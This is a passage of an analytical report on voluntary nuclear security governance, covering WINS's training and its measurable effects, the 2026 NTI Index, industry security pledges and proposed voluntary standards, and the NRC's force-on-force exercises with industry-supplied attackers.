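Mapanza Welly Sikananu, an official at Zambia's Radiation Protection Authority, said in WINS's 2025 report that the guides had "directly informed updates" to the country's draft nuclear security regulations. Sikananu said they had helped the authority include international obligations, such as those in the United Nations convention against nuclear terrorism.

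This statement is better evidence than general praise because it names a document that WINS may have changed. A regulation can also apply to every hospital and factory with a dangerous radioactive source, including those whose managers have never heard of WINS. But the regulations were still drafts, and they will make sources safer from theft only if Zambia adopts and enforces them and users comply. The authority might also have found much of the same advice in the IAEA's guides. WINS chose which statements to print, so we can't tell from them how often its guides have this effect.

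The operator Nuclear Facilities of Serbia has also praised WINS. When the company signed a partnership agreement with WINS, its director, Dalibor Arbutina, said staff had gained "priceless knowledge" over more than a decade of cooperation. Praise at a signing is weak evidence, and he didn't mention anything the company now does differently. The agreement does at least show that the company thought the relationship worth continuing.

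There is also a good argument that WINS works on the right problems. In 2012 intruders got into Y-12, an American nuclear weapons site with an annual security budget of $150 million. *Reconceptualising Nuclear Security as a Business Enabler* (Dewey, Hobbs and colleagues, 2020) uses the case to argue that spending a lot doesn't guarantee good security. It found that in this and many other incidents, the weaknesses lay in how people designed and maintained the systems, whether staff followed procedures, and whether anyone reported suspicious activity. Better management could fix many of these faults fairly cheaply, and WINS mainly teaches management.

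It is plausible that WINS has made nuclear sites more secure, but it is unclear by how much. Dewey and colleagues noted that few studies had examined how organisations try to build an effective security culture. Companies also share little of the information about near misses that might show whether training has reduced them.

### What companies publish about security

WINS has also studied how far companies and regulators publish the kind of security report that Howsley wanted, which leaves out the sensitive parts.

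For the first study, in 2014, WINS read the annual reports and social responsibility reports of the largest nuclear companies and their regulators in each country that planned to attend that year's Nuclear Security Summit in the Netherlands. WINS wanted to compare what the companies and regulators said about governing security with what they said about governing safety, and to collect good examples.

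The WINS study of 2016 covered the 53 states that had attended the summit. According to *Corporate Governance Arrangements for Nuclear Security* (Johnson, Dankers and Kratochvil, 2016), the study drew its criteria from voluntary measures that states could take to show that their security was effective. The authors, who all worked for WINS, also set out to identify what had improved since 2014.

The British government paid for a third edition, WINS's *Corporate Governance Arrangements for Nuclear Security, Report 2018* (2018). It put more emphasis on examples of good reporting and covered newer subjects, including cybersecurity and companies' legal duty of care. WINS planned to publish a new edition every two years.

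Companies often give security less prominence than safety in their social responsibility programmes, according to Dewey and colleagues, who cite a WINS study. They add that some countries put much more effort than others into engaging the public.

It is hard to identify a trend from these studies because WINS changed its framework between the first and the second. A company could do better in 2016 because WINS had asked different questions. Since the companies' reports are public, somebody could fix this without much work by applying one short checklist to every annual report since 2008. The checklist could record, for instance, whether each report names an executive responsible for security and whether it says how often the board discusses the subject.

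Even a clear improvement would be weak evidence that WINS had made sites more secure, because the summits were pressing governments and companies to say more about security during the same years. A company can also publish an excellent page about its governance while half its cameras are broken.

### The 2026 NTI Index

NTI's Nuclear Security Index gives a broader picture. NTI published the latest edition on 15 September 2026. Its researchers and Economist Enterprise, a research business, use public information to assess 175 countries and Taiwan. NTI divides the results into three rankings:

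- how well the 22 countries with at least a kilogram of bomb material protect it from theft
- how much the other 154 countries and areas support efforts against theft
- how well 48 countries and areas protect nuclear facilities from sabotage

The scores for the first and third rankings cover five subjects: the amount of material or number of sites, the security measures in place, international commitments, domestic law and regulation, and wider risks such as corruption and war. NTI updates its criteria for each edition and rescores earlier editions, so that a country's score doesn't change just because the criteria did. For 2026 it substantially rewrote the questions on cybersecurity and began to map how close armed conflicts were to nuclear facilities.

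In the previous edition, in 2023, NTI had already found that the median score of countries with bomb material had dropped by 2.5 points, the first fall in the index's history. Their median score for preventing insider threats had also stopped rising for the first time since 2014. NTI's *Strengthen Security Culture & Mitigate Insider Threats* attributes this to worse staff vetting in France.

The 2026 results are no more encouraging. NTI says vetting and other measures against insiders are still weak or absent. It found that most countries' cybersecurity rules were out of date, incomplete or untested against current threats, and that efforts to strengthen regulators and technical institutions had stalled entirely. According to NTI, only 12 of the 50 countries and areas with bomb material or nuclear facilities require sites to assess their cybersecurity every year. Since 2023, no country has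 begun requiring joint exercises between site guards and outside forces, and only Finland and Switzerland have begun requiring annual tests.

NTI sees a more hopeful trend in 12 countries that have kept improving their own security and helping others. But scores have fallen for Russia and the United States, the two countries with the most bomb material. Russia's score fell mainly because it suspended important international cooperation and produced more material. The American score had a record fall, mostly because the NRC lost its independence.

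*How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) describes how President Trump fired a Democratic member of the commission, gave some of its authority to the Energy Department, required the White House to review all draft rules and replaced the chair. These changes did not immediately reduce the guards or fences at American plants, but a regulator under political pressure may later accept weaker security or fail to insist on repairs.

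### Why the index can't isolate WINS

These trends don't show whether WINS has succeeded or failed. Its membership grew by 12 percent in 2025 while progress in the index was stalling, but WINS can't appoint an American regulator or stop a war. The earlier gains aren't proof of success either, because many governments tightened their rules during the years of the Nuclear Security Summits.

The larger problem is that NTI scores countries, mainly on what their governments require and have promised, whereas WINS mostly trains individuals. If a security manager takes a WINS course and then persuades a plant to repair its alarms faster, the plant becomes more secure, but the country's score will probably stay the same because no law has changed. If fighting then breaks out near the plant, the score may fall even though the plant's alarms work better than before.

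Zambia's new regulations might not affect its score much either. The country has no bomb material or nuclear reactor, and NTI doesn't score security measures at sites in such countries. NTI checks whether their laws require users to protect radioactive sources, but only in a separate, unscored assessment. The rankings may therefore barely reflect the best example of WINS's influence on a regulator.

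Comparing countries with many WINS members to countries with few wouldn't show whether WINS has made sites more secure. A government that cares about nuclear security is more likely both to write good rules and to send its staff on courses, so countries with more members could have higher security scores even if the courses achieved nothing. Countries with more members could also have lower scores, if donors concentrated their scholarships on countries with weak security.

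NTI is also too close to WINS to be an ideal judge of it. NTI led the founding of WINS, and Kathleen Heppell-Masys, a WINS board member, was on the expert panel that advised NTI on the 2026 index. After the 2020 edition, NTI (2021) published a list matching its recommendations to governments with WINS guides that might help. These ties are no reason to distrust the country scores, since the index isn't an evaluation of WINS. They would matter more if someone used the scores as proof that WINS works.

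NTI had no WINS guide on that list to suggest for its recommendation to reduce stocks of bomb material. Getting rid of the material is the surest way to prevent its theft, and governments make that decision.

### An early outside view

Debra Decker and Kathryn Rauhut (2016) looked at the WINS Academy from outside in *Nuclear Energy*, a paper for the Stimson Center, an American research institute. The paper drew on more than 150 confidential interviews about nuclear security. It reported that 600 people from over 70 countries had registered in the Academy's first year, and that WINS was starting to collect data on its impact. WINS hoped to show "measurable increases in organizational performance and reductions in risk".

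They thought that if WINS could show that certified staff made a site more secure, insurers, lenders and regulators could offer better terms to operators that employed more of these staff. Without proof, companies tend to see security training as a cost with no clear benefit.

Decker and Rauhut were sympathetic to WINS. Rauhut had been an adviser to it, and they wanted it to lead an effort to write security standards for the industry. Yet even they presented the effect on risk as something WINS hoped to demonstrate in future. In its report for 2025, WINS still counted certificates and scholarships, and gave no figures for changes in performance or risk at the sites where certificate holders work.

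### A study that could settle it

A better test would compare sites that take part in a WINS programme with similar sites that don't. Suppose 72 sites agree to join. Reviewers first inspect them all, using the same list of checks, such as whether the alarms work, how quickly the site cancels the passes of people who leave, and whether staff challenge a stranger without a badge. The organisers then draw lots to decide which half of the sites get a WINS peer review and training for their managers straight away, and which half wait two years. After the two years, reviewers who don't know which sites had the programme inspect them all again.

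Drawing lots to decide which sites get help first matters because sites that volunteer may already be improving. Comparing the first group with a group that waits also accounts for changes that affect every site, such as a new regulation. If the first group went from passing 60 percent of the checks to passing 72 percent, while the waiting group rose from 60 to 67 percent, the best estimate of the programme's effect would be 12 minus 7, or 5 percentage points.

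The study would need a fairly large number of sites. If the standard deviation of the change in score across sites were about 15 points, a study with 36 sites in each group would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of 10 points. Detecting an effect of 5 points would take about 140 sites in each group. It would be very hard to recruit that many nuclear power plants, but there are many more hospitals and factories with radioactive sources. WINS and the irradiation industry already have a method for assessing some of these sites, so they would be a sensible place to start, but the results might not apply to a reactor with armed guards.

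Secrecy would make the study harder to run but needn't prevent it. Reviewers with the right clearances could inspect the sites in their own country and give the researchers only the scores. Differences between countries' design basis threats would matter less than they do for a ranking, because the researchers would compare each site with its own earlier score.

A more awkward problem is that managers at the waiting sites could probably join WINS and read the same guides, since it checks applicants' credentials but doesn't charge them. The study would then measure what reviews and training add to the guides, and would miss any benefit WINS had already brought to both groups. Attacks are also too rare for the study to count how many were prevented. The closest substitute would be force-on-force exercises at the sites that have guards.

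The cost would be considerable. If five reviewers visited each of 72 sites twice, for a week each time, they would need 720 weeks of work, or about 15 years of one person's time. WINS shouldn't evaluate its own work, so donors or regulators would have to pay someone else to do it.

Donors could begin with a smaller study, using the hundreds of Academy scholarships they already fund each year. When there are more qualified applicants than places, WINS could choose among them by lottery. A researcher could later ask both the winners and the losers what had changed at their workplaces, and employers could confirm some of the answers. This would test only the course, but it would cost little more than the scholarships themselves.

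Regulators already hold some of the data for a larger study. The NRC inspects security at every American nuclear power plant and gives Congress the combined results each year, most recently in its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. It could check whether plants improved after their security managers earned a WINS certificate, and publish the averages without naming any plant. But it may soon lose one of the best measures, its own inspections with simulated terrorist attacks, which tested the guards at every operating reactor once every three years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* reported in April 2026 that the NRC had decided to phase these inspections out.

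## Did the nuclear industry set security standards for itself?

Nuclear companies made security promises at four industry summits between 2010 and 2016, but those promises did not become a standard that operators had to meet. The industry summits took place alongside the government Nuclear Security Summits so that companies could show world leaders what they were doing.

In Seoul in March 2012, 118 companies and international organisations issued a nine-point statement on what industry could do for security and safety. The Korea Times (2012) named France's Areva and China National Nuclear Corporation among them. About 200 people from 36 countries attended the Seoul meeting, according to AFP's *Nuclear power only option despite Fukushima* (2012). The Amsterdam summit two years later was about the same size. World Nuclear News' *Continuous improvement for nuclear security* (2014) reports that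 the participants' first recommendation was to build national and international guidance into companies' security measures. They also supported converting research reactors to fuel that is useless for bombs "where technically and economically feasible", a condition that leaves companies considerable discretion.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's policy organisation, ran the last summit, which drew more than 350 people to Washington in 2016. According to the organisers' press release, *Joint Industry Statement Delivered to Nuclear Security Summit* (PR Newswire, 2016), participants promised to secure all nuclear and radiological material in industrial use effectively, to aim for excellence in cybersecurity rather than mere compliance, and to keep improving, partly through peer reviews and training.

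Some of the promises were more specific. Decker, Umayam and colleagues (2017) point out in *Re-energizing Nuclear Security*, a Stimson Center paper, that earlier statements had usually asked only security staff to be "demonstrably competent", whereas the 2016 statement extended this to senior executives. Participants also asked WANO to consider security in its reviews.

### Did anyone check?

Nobody seems to have had the job of checking whether companies kept these promises. Decker and colleagues describe them as non-binding expressions of intent from a small part of the world's industry. They write that the working groups' recommendations would depend on good leadership, and on governments, campaigners and the public holding companies to account. The public would find this difficult because "effectively securing" material has no agreed meaning and most of the evidence is secret.

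WANO doesn't appear to have done what the summit asked of it. It still describes its reviews as covering safety and reliability.

WINS examined 44 operators' annual reports from 2014 and 2015, by which time the industry had held three summits. About 80 percent discussed corporate governance, but only 9 percent, or about four companies, mentioned a nuclear security policy, according to Umayam, Rauhut and colleagues in *An Industry-Led Governance Framework for Demonstrating Strong Security*. A company can have a good policy without publishing it, but the summits had evidently not made it normal to disclose one.

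The organisers said the 2016 statement reflected an international consensus, but Kaser and Howsley say that the drafting did not fully include the industry, and that companies disagreed about the promises and how far their responsibilities went. A company that had never agreed to the statement would have had little reason to carry it out.

### The steering group

Shortly before the 2016 summit, Jack Edlow, who chaired its advisory board, said that the industry would continue its security work whatever happened to political cooperation between governments (Tabirian, 2016, *Industry Pledges to Continue Nuclear Security Efforts Ahead of Summit*). That September, industry representatives announced the Nuclear Industry Steering Group for Security, which would continue this work and consist mainly of senior executives.

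*Industry's Potential Role in Implementing the CPPNM Amendment and Improving Nuclear Security* (Decker, Howsley and Rauhut, 2016) gives the group's terms of reference. The group was to share operating experience and endorse papers on cost-effective security, promote good training, keep companies' governance of security effective, and represent the industry to the IAEA and other international bodies. Decker and her co-authors welcomed it because they thought most earlier summit statements had listed achievements or hopes without setting out a plan of work.

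The group achieved very little. Barrow, who worked on international nuclear security for the British government before joining Nuclear Transport Solutions, found in 2023 that it had produced no notable outputs, had been "reformed" in 2018, and no longer appeared to meet. WINS, which advertised an industry briefing by the group, is still operating.

Barrow thinks the industry's momentum faded quickly after the summits ended. When the parties to the amended Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material met in 2022 to review it, only 11 non-governmental organisations attended as observers. Barrow's employer was the only nuclear company among them, and the World Nuclear Transport Institute the only industry association. Governments are partly to blame because some resist closer links between the IAEA and industry, but Barrow also saw little sign that most companies wanted to take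 part.

The summits had given companies a deadline for reaching agreement and an audience of presidents and prime ministers. The steering group had neither, and it also had to win over trade bodies that already spoke for the industry.

### The World Nuclear Association's working group

The World Nuclear Association is an industry body whose members include reactor builders, plant operators, fuel suppliers and uranium miners. It reorganised its security working group in 2018, partly so that companies could discuss the summit promises they disagreed about. Under terms agreed in 2019, members share good practice and settle on an industry view, but don't discuss classified information.

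The group's two-year programme covered insider threats, cybersecurity, the links between safety and security, and lessons from other industries. The group also wrote briefings that companies could use to train new staff. The association encourages its members to report publicly on security, and observes the IAEA committee that approves security guidance. These are ways of sharing information and lobbying. The terms of reference don't require any company to meet a standard or accept inspection.

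Kaser and Howsley, who wrote about the group's work in 2020, explain why companies might not want such a requirement. A nuclear plant sells the same electricity as its competitors, often at a price set by the market, so it can't charge customers more for being well guarded. It has to pay for extra security by running better or cutting something else. They also argue that fear of terrorism can push governments to demand protection against unlikely armed assaults when cyberattacks are a more common problem. That may be true, but a trade association also has a financial interest in making this argument, because guards are expensive.

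The association made an agreement with WINS in 2025. This could help WINS reach more companies, but neither body can compel an operator to improve its security.

### A standard that pays for itself

Debra Decker and Kathryn Rauhut of the Stimson Center thought companies would accept a standard if they gained something by meeting it. In 2016 they proposed "voluntary consensus standards". Companies, insurers, lenders and regulators would write these together, and no law would impose them. Decker and Rauhut suggested starting with subjects that already worried the industry, such as cybersecurity and insider threats, and wanted WINS to lead the work with the World Nuclear Association.

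Here is how it might work for an imaginary utility with one reactor, whose contractors connect to some of its computers from outside to do maintenance:

1. **Agreeing on the standard.** WINS brings the parties together, and they settle on a few rules. A contractor's login must work only while the job lasts, and anyone who leaves must lose their pass and login the same day.
2. **Adopting it.** The utility's board signs up and spends €500,000 a year on software and staff.
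3. **Checking.** An independent auditor looks at the records of 60 people who have left and finds that nine could still log in a week later. The utility fixes the problem, and the auditor returns and issues a certificate.
4. **Sharing the result.** The regulator sees the detailed findings, the insurer and the bank see a summary, and the public learns only that the utility has passed.
5. **Rewarding the utility.** The insurer and the bank offer better terms, and the regulator counts the certificate as evidence of compliance. If someone sues after an attack, the utility can use it to show that it took reasonable care.

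The fourth step sensibly addresses the secrecy problem, because an insurer doesn't need to know which logins were still open. Decker and Rauhut acknowledge that people might be less honest with reviewers if the results were shared outside the company. The fifth step is the hardest, because the scheme depends on the rewards being large enough.

### Would an insurer pay?

Suppose the insurer believes the utility has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of suffering an attack that would cost the insurer €1 billion. Its expected loss is €100,000 a year. If the standard halved the risk, the insurer would save €50,000 a year on average, a tenth of what the utility spends. Insurers charge extra for rare disasters, so the discount could be somewhat larger, but it probably wouldn't cover the utility's cost.

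The insurer couldn't easily confirm that the risk had halved, either. If all of the world's roughly 440 working power reactors faced this risk, there would be one such attack about every 23 years, or about every 45 years if they all adopted the standard. A few decades of experience wouldn't be enough to tell these rates apart.

Insurers act on judgement when they lack statistics. Decker and Rauhut learned from interviews that insurers typically survey a plant for three to five days, and may be allowed to read WANO's recommendations. They charge more for new plants and for old ones near the end of their licences. Some have refused or restricted cover after a poor survey, but other insurers then took the business. Premiums are such a small part of a plant's costs that they rarely get a director's attention.

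Decker and Rauhut therefore preferred to make a minimum standard a condition of insurance. Directors would certainly take the threat of losing cover seriously. But the same competition could defeat this plan, since a less cautious insurer could drop the condition. The American plants' mutual insurer avoids the problem because the utilities own it and share its losses. Elsewhere, national groups of insurers take on parts of one another's nuclear risks, which gives them a reason to set a common condition, but they would still have to agree on one.

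Cyber insurance may be the best place to try this. Insurers told Decker and Rauhut they wanted to help write cyber standards so that they would understand the risk before covering it. An operator that can't buy enough cyber insurance might value being able to buy more over a small discount on its existing policy. Even then, the worst losses would be too large to insure without a government's help.

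Lenders might have more influence over a new plant, because finance is the biggest obstacle to building one and a bank can attach conditions to its loan. They would have much less influence over a plant whose owner had already repaid the loans.

### Would a written standard help in court?

In the worst case, a certificate would do little to help the utility in court. International nuclear liability treaties make the operator strictly liable if an incident releases enough radiation, so it must compensate people even if it wasn't careless. The treaties also cap what it must pay, so taxpayers and victims bear much of the cost of a very large disaster. Both rules weaken the financial case for doing more than the regulator requires.

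The certificate would matter more if an attack released no radiation. Suppose a hacker uses an old contractor login to shut the reactor down for three weeks, and factories that lost power sue. The nuclear treaties wouldn't apply, so the court might ask whether the utility had taken reasonable care. Written evidence of precautions could help the company defend itself, which Umayam and colleagues consider one of the most promising incentives. The factories might have a weak case anyway, since many legal systems make it hard to recover purely financial losses caused by negligence.

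A standard could also increase a company's liability. If the utility had signed up but left the login open, the factories' lawyers could quote the rule it broke. The auditor's first report would be even more damaging if it had identified the fault and the utility had done nothing. But a company that never signed up might have to explain why it ignored precautions that its competitors thought reasonable.

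This is good for the public because it puts pressure on careless companies. Decker and Rauhut note that WINS wanted boards to know more about their potential liability so that they would adopt better practices. But a company's lawyers might well advise it not to help write a rule that others could later use against it.

The proposal's supporters also argued that companies should define good practice before governments did it for them. Decker and colleagues give an example from 1983, when the NRC proposed that companies notify it several times about certain foreign nuclear shipments crossing the United States. After companies objected, the NRC required only one notification, with 10 days' notice instead of 14. This shows that companies can make a rule less burdensome, but they did it by commenting on a government draft, without writing a standard of their own.

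### How far the proposal got

WINS explored insurance and other market incentives at three roundtables between 2011 and 2013. In *The Quest for Nuclear Security Standards*, Decker and Rauhut (2016) drew on their own interviews to propose a regional pilot with standards for cybersecurity, export controls and a combined safety and security culture. They asked the leaders at that year's government summit to support it.

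By about 2017 they and their colleagues were working on something much smaller, a list of questions for companies to answer in their annual reports and reports to regulators. WINS had published the first version in 2016, and a working group at the industry summit had revised it. The questions include how the board oversees security, how the company decides what risk is acceptable, and whether it regularly tests its defences. Umayam and colleagues, who included Howsley and John Barrett, now the chair of WINS, were still collecting comments from companies and refining the detailed questions.

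The list had no pass mark, auditor or promised discount. It might still have been useful, because a board without oversight arrangements might have set them up if a director had to describe them in public. The hope was that the steering group would help develop the list, but the group faded away. Barrow's 2023 account of industry's role in nuclear security doesn't mention any standard that insurers or lenders would reward.

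Reactor exporters adopted a voluntary code that covers security. The Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, began bringing them together in 2008, and under the resulting code they are expected to build physical and cyber protection into their designs. But the exporters review their own compliance, and the code is not meant for companies that run plants.

### Governments or operators?

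One explanation for the lack of binding security standards is that governments didn't want them. The original 1979 convention dealt mainly with material in international transport because states were reluctant to accept more. When they extended it to domestic sites, the United States and many others had a "bottom-line requirement" that it include the words "reasonable and practicable", according to a Senate report quoted by Decker and colleagues. The extension then took 11 years to come into force. Decker and Rauhut concluded in 2016 that ministers were unlikely to agree on binding standards in the foreseeable future, so they proposed voluntary ones.

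This explains why there is no strict treaty, but not why companies failed to adopt a standard themselves. Governments keep the design basis threat secret, but few governments would object if operators agreed to cancel employees' logins on the day they leave.

Some direct evidence supports the other explanation, that operators saw too little to gain. In 2014 the International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes technical standards, published one on protecting the computers that control nuclear plants. According to Decker and Rauhut, two years later there was still no process for certifying that a plant met it, because nobody had asked for one. Well over 100 companies, however, held certificates from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for the quality of their nuclear components. Those certificates can require heavy investment, but customers insist on them, reportedly including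 China for the parts it imports, whereas electricity customers don't ask power companies for security certificates.

The two explanations also reinforce each other. Kaser and Howsley observe that when the state decides how to protect a plant, its managers come to see security only as a way to satisfy the regulator, and see no point in thinking about it further. Those managers are unlikely to volunteer for a second set of rules, particularly when the first has already become more expensive. Decker and colleagues estimate that nuclear facilities' spending on security tripled after September 2001.

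## What happened when the industry supplied the attackers in its own security tests?

American nuclear companies took over part of the government's main test of their guards, although they never wrote a binding security standard for themselves. In the test, called a force-on-force exercise, a trained team stages a mock attack on a nuclear plant and the guards try to stop it. In 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's lobby, hired the security company Wackenhut to provide the attackers. Wackenhut also guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants.

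### How a mock attack works

The NRC described the current procedure in a 2026 paper for its commissioners. Inspectors spend a week at the plant, touring the site, studying its defence plan and discussing possible attacks. They then write scenarios, which the attackers turn into detailed plans for the inspectors to approve. The attackers may use only the numbers and weapons in the design basis threat. The operator has about two weeks to prepare and can object to anything it thinks is unrealistic.

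During the exercise both sides fire blanks, and laser equipment records the hits. Controllers follow the participants, enforce the rules and announce events that nobody can safely stage, such as an explosion. A second set of guards stays on duty to protect the plant.

The inspectors have traditionally given one of three verdicts. An exercise is "effective" if the guards protect the equipment the inspectors chose as the target, and "ineffective" if the attackers destroy or disable all of it in the simulation. It is "indeterminate" if the exercise goes so wrong that nobody can tell. After an ineffective exercise, the operator has to correct the weakness.

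### Why NEI hired Wackenhut

Mock attackers had come mostly from the industry since the tests began in 1982. Some were police officers or guards from other plants, but others worked at the plant they were attacking. The NRC suspended the exercises after September 2001, and when it ran trial versions in 2003, it found the attackers were often not good enough.

NRC staff gave the commissioners five options, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006). The staff recommended a standing team that the industry would recruit and train to NRC standards. An NRC team would have meant hiring 40 people, which the staff didn't think they could do by the October 2004 deadline. The Energy Department had offered to supply attackers, but the staff's paper didn't mention the offer. The inspector general later concluded that the offer was workable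 and should have been one of the options.

The NRC official who developed the options had INPO in mind. He expected companies to lend guards to the team for two or three years, after which the guards would go home and teach their colleagues what they had learned. He never considered that NEI might hire a security firm instead. NEI received two bids and in June 2004 gave Wackenhut a three-year contract, because the company had relevant experience and could start in time.

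The Project on Government Oversight (POGO), an American watchdog group, told the NRC's chairman that this was worse than "the proverbial fox guarding the henhouse". By its count, Wackenhut guarded 30 of the 64 plants.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, also questioned the attackers' independence under the contract. Its testimony to a House subcommittee, *Preliminary Observations on Efforts to Improve Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (Wells, 2004), also described a mock attack in June 2003 at Oak Ridge, a government nuclear site in Tennessee, where the company's guards had done unusually well. Investigators found signs that the guards might have cheated, perhaps in many tests since the mid-1980s. The guards had allegedly studied the attack plans beforehand and disabled the sensors that showed when they had been shot.

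### The industry's defence

In September 2004, NEI promised that the manager of the attackers would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive, that the team would include guards from sites Wackenhut didn't protect, and that nobody would attack their home plant. About a third of the team did come from other firms. Wackenhut also argued that there was no real conflict of interest, because the NRC controlled the exercises and judged the results.

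Another argument was that the old system had been worse. The NRC (2004) pointed out that the new attackers would have to meet standards for fitness, training and knowledge of attack strategies, and would be better trained than their predecessors. One commissioner told the inspector general that people should have worried more about the earlier tests, in which plants drew the attackers from their own guard forces.

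This argument is convincing as a comparison with the past, but NEI deserves little credit for the improvement. In 2003 NEI wanted to leave the teams as they were and worried that a single team would become too skilled. The argument also doesn't show that Wackenhut was a better choice than the Energy Department's team or a pool of borrowed guards.

Congress passed a rule on such conflicts in August 2005. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, the NRC must evaluate plants' security at least every three years, using force-on-force exercises. It must also mitigate any conflict of interest that could influence the results, "as the Commission determines to be necessary and appropriate". The NRC therefore decides how much mitigation is enough, and the law doesn't stop a guard company from supplying the attackers.

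The inspector general reported in May 2006 that NEI and Wackenhut had taken reasonable steps, and that the NRC's inspectors seemed able to spot irregularities. Investigators watched exercises at three plants and saw no sign of cheating. But the inspector general found that nobody could guarantee a complete separation between Wackenhut's attackers and its guards. NEI's promises were voluntary, so the NRC couldn't enforce them.

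The test dates also reached too many people. The NRC sent a six-month schedule to NEI, which only passed it on to Wackenhut. An operator's employee on loan to NEI may have told the operator about a coming test at one of its plants. In March 2006 the manager whose job was to keep the attackers separate from the guards moved to another post at Wackenhut.

### What GAO saw

GAO staff watched three of the new inspections, at two sites, for GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006). By November 2005, the NRC had inspected 20 of the 65 sites and said they had generally performed well.

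In one inspection that GAO watched, attackers got into the plant's protected area in all three exercises and reached their targets in two, though it was unclear whether the guards had "shot" them first. The laser equipment had caused problems, and some of the controllers were plant employees who had volunteered and had no background in security. The NRC ordered immediate changes and a second inspection. The operator told GAO that it spent another $37 million on security over the next six months, and its guards then defended the plant successfully.

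A realistic test can reveal weaknesses that a review of written plans can miss. Wells had found in 2004 that plants' written security plans relied almost entirely on a standard template and didn't state where the guards would be stationed. An inspector could have approved such a plan without discovering that the defences didn't work.

GAO also noticed ways guards might have gained an unfair advantage. During a safety check before one exercise, a plant employee made gestures that could have revealed the targets. Attacks tended to start soon after the agreed period opened, so guards could guess when to expect them. Brian said in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security* that some might call such behaviour cheating. GAO was more cautious, and most of the problems it described could have occurred no matter who employed the attackers.

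The industry may also have influenced how strong the attackers were. When the NRC revised the design basis threat in 2003, its staff dropped certain weapons from their draft after companies objected. NRC officials told GAO that further analysis of the intelligence had led to the changes. GAO thought the process at least made it look as if the NRC had based the threat partly on what companies considered feasible to defend against.

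### How this differs from INPO

INPO's evaluators also come from the industry, so using industry staff can't be the whole problem, but their incentives are different. An engineer on loan from another utility loses little by finding fault with the host plant, and the engineer's employer benefits if a weak plant improves. A Wackenhut attacker who defeated Wackenhut guards would embarrass the company in front of a customer. NEI also had less reason than INPO to expose problems, because it represents the operators that would have to pay to fix them.

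INPO's evaluations are also separate from the NRC's inspections, so if INPO is too lenient, NRC inspectors may still find the problem. But Wackenhut's attackers were part of the NRC's own test, so a half-hearted attack would have made the official result unreliable. The main safeguard was that NRC inspectors planned the exercises, watched them and decided the outcome, whereas INPO reaches its own verdicts.

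NEI could have reduced the conflict by following the NRC planner's model more closely, borrowing guards from many companies and never sending them to a plant guarded by their own employer.

### Peach Bottom again

Control-room operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant slept on shift in the 1980s. By March 2007, Exelon ran the plant and Wackenhut guarded it. That month, an NRC inspector there received a letter about sleeping guards and excessive overtime. A former employee had written it, according to POGO's *Security Warnings Ignored at Peach Bottom Nuclear Power Plant*.

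Someone at the NRC suggested closing the case because the letter's author didn't want the agency to make contact, and argued that the letter contradicted itself. The NRC wrote to Exelon about the plant at the end of April. The NRC Office of the Inspector General later recounted that the agency's regional office decided in August that the concerns were unsubstantiated and closed the file. POGO called the affair a perfect example of why the NRC shouldn't let operators investigate their own management failures.

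But a guard had filmed colleagues asleep in the room where they waited between patrols. In September the New York television station WCBS gave the video to the NRC, and it was soon on national television.

The NRC sent a special inspection team to the plant from 21 to 28 September and had Exelon confirm in writing how it would fix the problem. Exelon replaced Wackenhut with its own guard force in November, and the NRC oversaw the plant more closely than usual. In February 2008 the NRC told senators that an internal review had recommended better inspections and better handling of such warnings (NRC 2008).

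Plants knew the date of a mock attack 8 to 12 weeks ahead, so these tests, like INPO's visits in the 1980s, were a poor way to catch people asleep. In both decades people inside the plant knew what was going on. The NRC acted on their complaint in 1987 but dismissed the first warning in 2007. Government inspectors can therefore fail in the same way as an industry body if they rely too heavily on the company's account.

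### Who supplies the attackers now?

The industry still supplies the attackers. NEI manages one team, and the power companies Entergy and NextEra manage another. Since 2019 the NRC has allowed operators to propose more teams for its approval. Advisers from the US military's Special Operations Command help the NRC oversee the attackers.

The NRC lists three main protections against conflicts of interest in the exercises it leads: an independent team of attackers, standard laser equipment, and scenarios that its own inspectors write. It uses none of them when it observes an exercise that an operator runs for itself.

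That gap matters more now because the NRC leads fewer exercises. In 2014 it cut the number at each plant from three to two per inspection cycle. Since 1 January 2026 it has led only one every three years, and it also observes one of the operator's own exercises.

In July 2025, two months after President Trump ordered the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens on operators, NEI went further and asked the NRC to stop leading exercises at operating plants. In *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*, King (2026) proposed a compromise on behalf of the NRC's staff. Each inspection would include two exercises, and operators could write the scenarios if the NRC approved them. The staff warned that a single exercise might end quickly or test only one narrow line of attack.

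The commissioners chose something closer to NEI's request. In April 2026 they approved a phase-out that will end NRC-led exercises by 2028, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). After that, operators will lead the exercises and NRC staff will observe one of them.

Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told Nuclear News that the agency would never give up all control. It will still choose the target. Groom thinks the scenarios will be more realistic because operators know their own plants. The NRC will also stop labelling exercises effective or ineffective, which he expects will help both sides focus on learning instead of winning.

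He may be right that operators will be more open about mistakes if they don't fear a bad mark. But the NRC is giving up a source of pressure much like INPO's grades. NRC staff told the commissioners in 2026 that inspectors were still finding deficiencies, including ineffective exercises, at plants that had been through several earlier rounds of testing.

Operators will therefore have a much larger part in testing themselves than they did in 2004, when NEI supplied the attackers but the NRC planned and ran the exercise. The new arrangement is also less like INPO's peer inspections. The 2005 law still requires the NRC to evaluate security and deal with conflicts of interest. It could do so by requiring outside attackers and standard laser equipment in the operator-led exercises too.

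The NRC may also give operators more freedom over the defences themselves. In June 2026, NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* proposed moving away from prescriptive rules on physical security. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, said the existing rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past", according to Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes*. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objected that the aim was simply to save reactor owners money. Flexible rules can work well, but a regulator that prescribes less depends more on reliable tests of whether the guards can stop an attack.

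## What have voluntary security schemes achieved in other industries?

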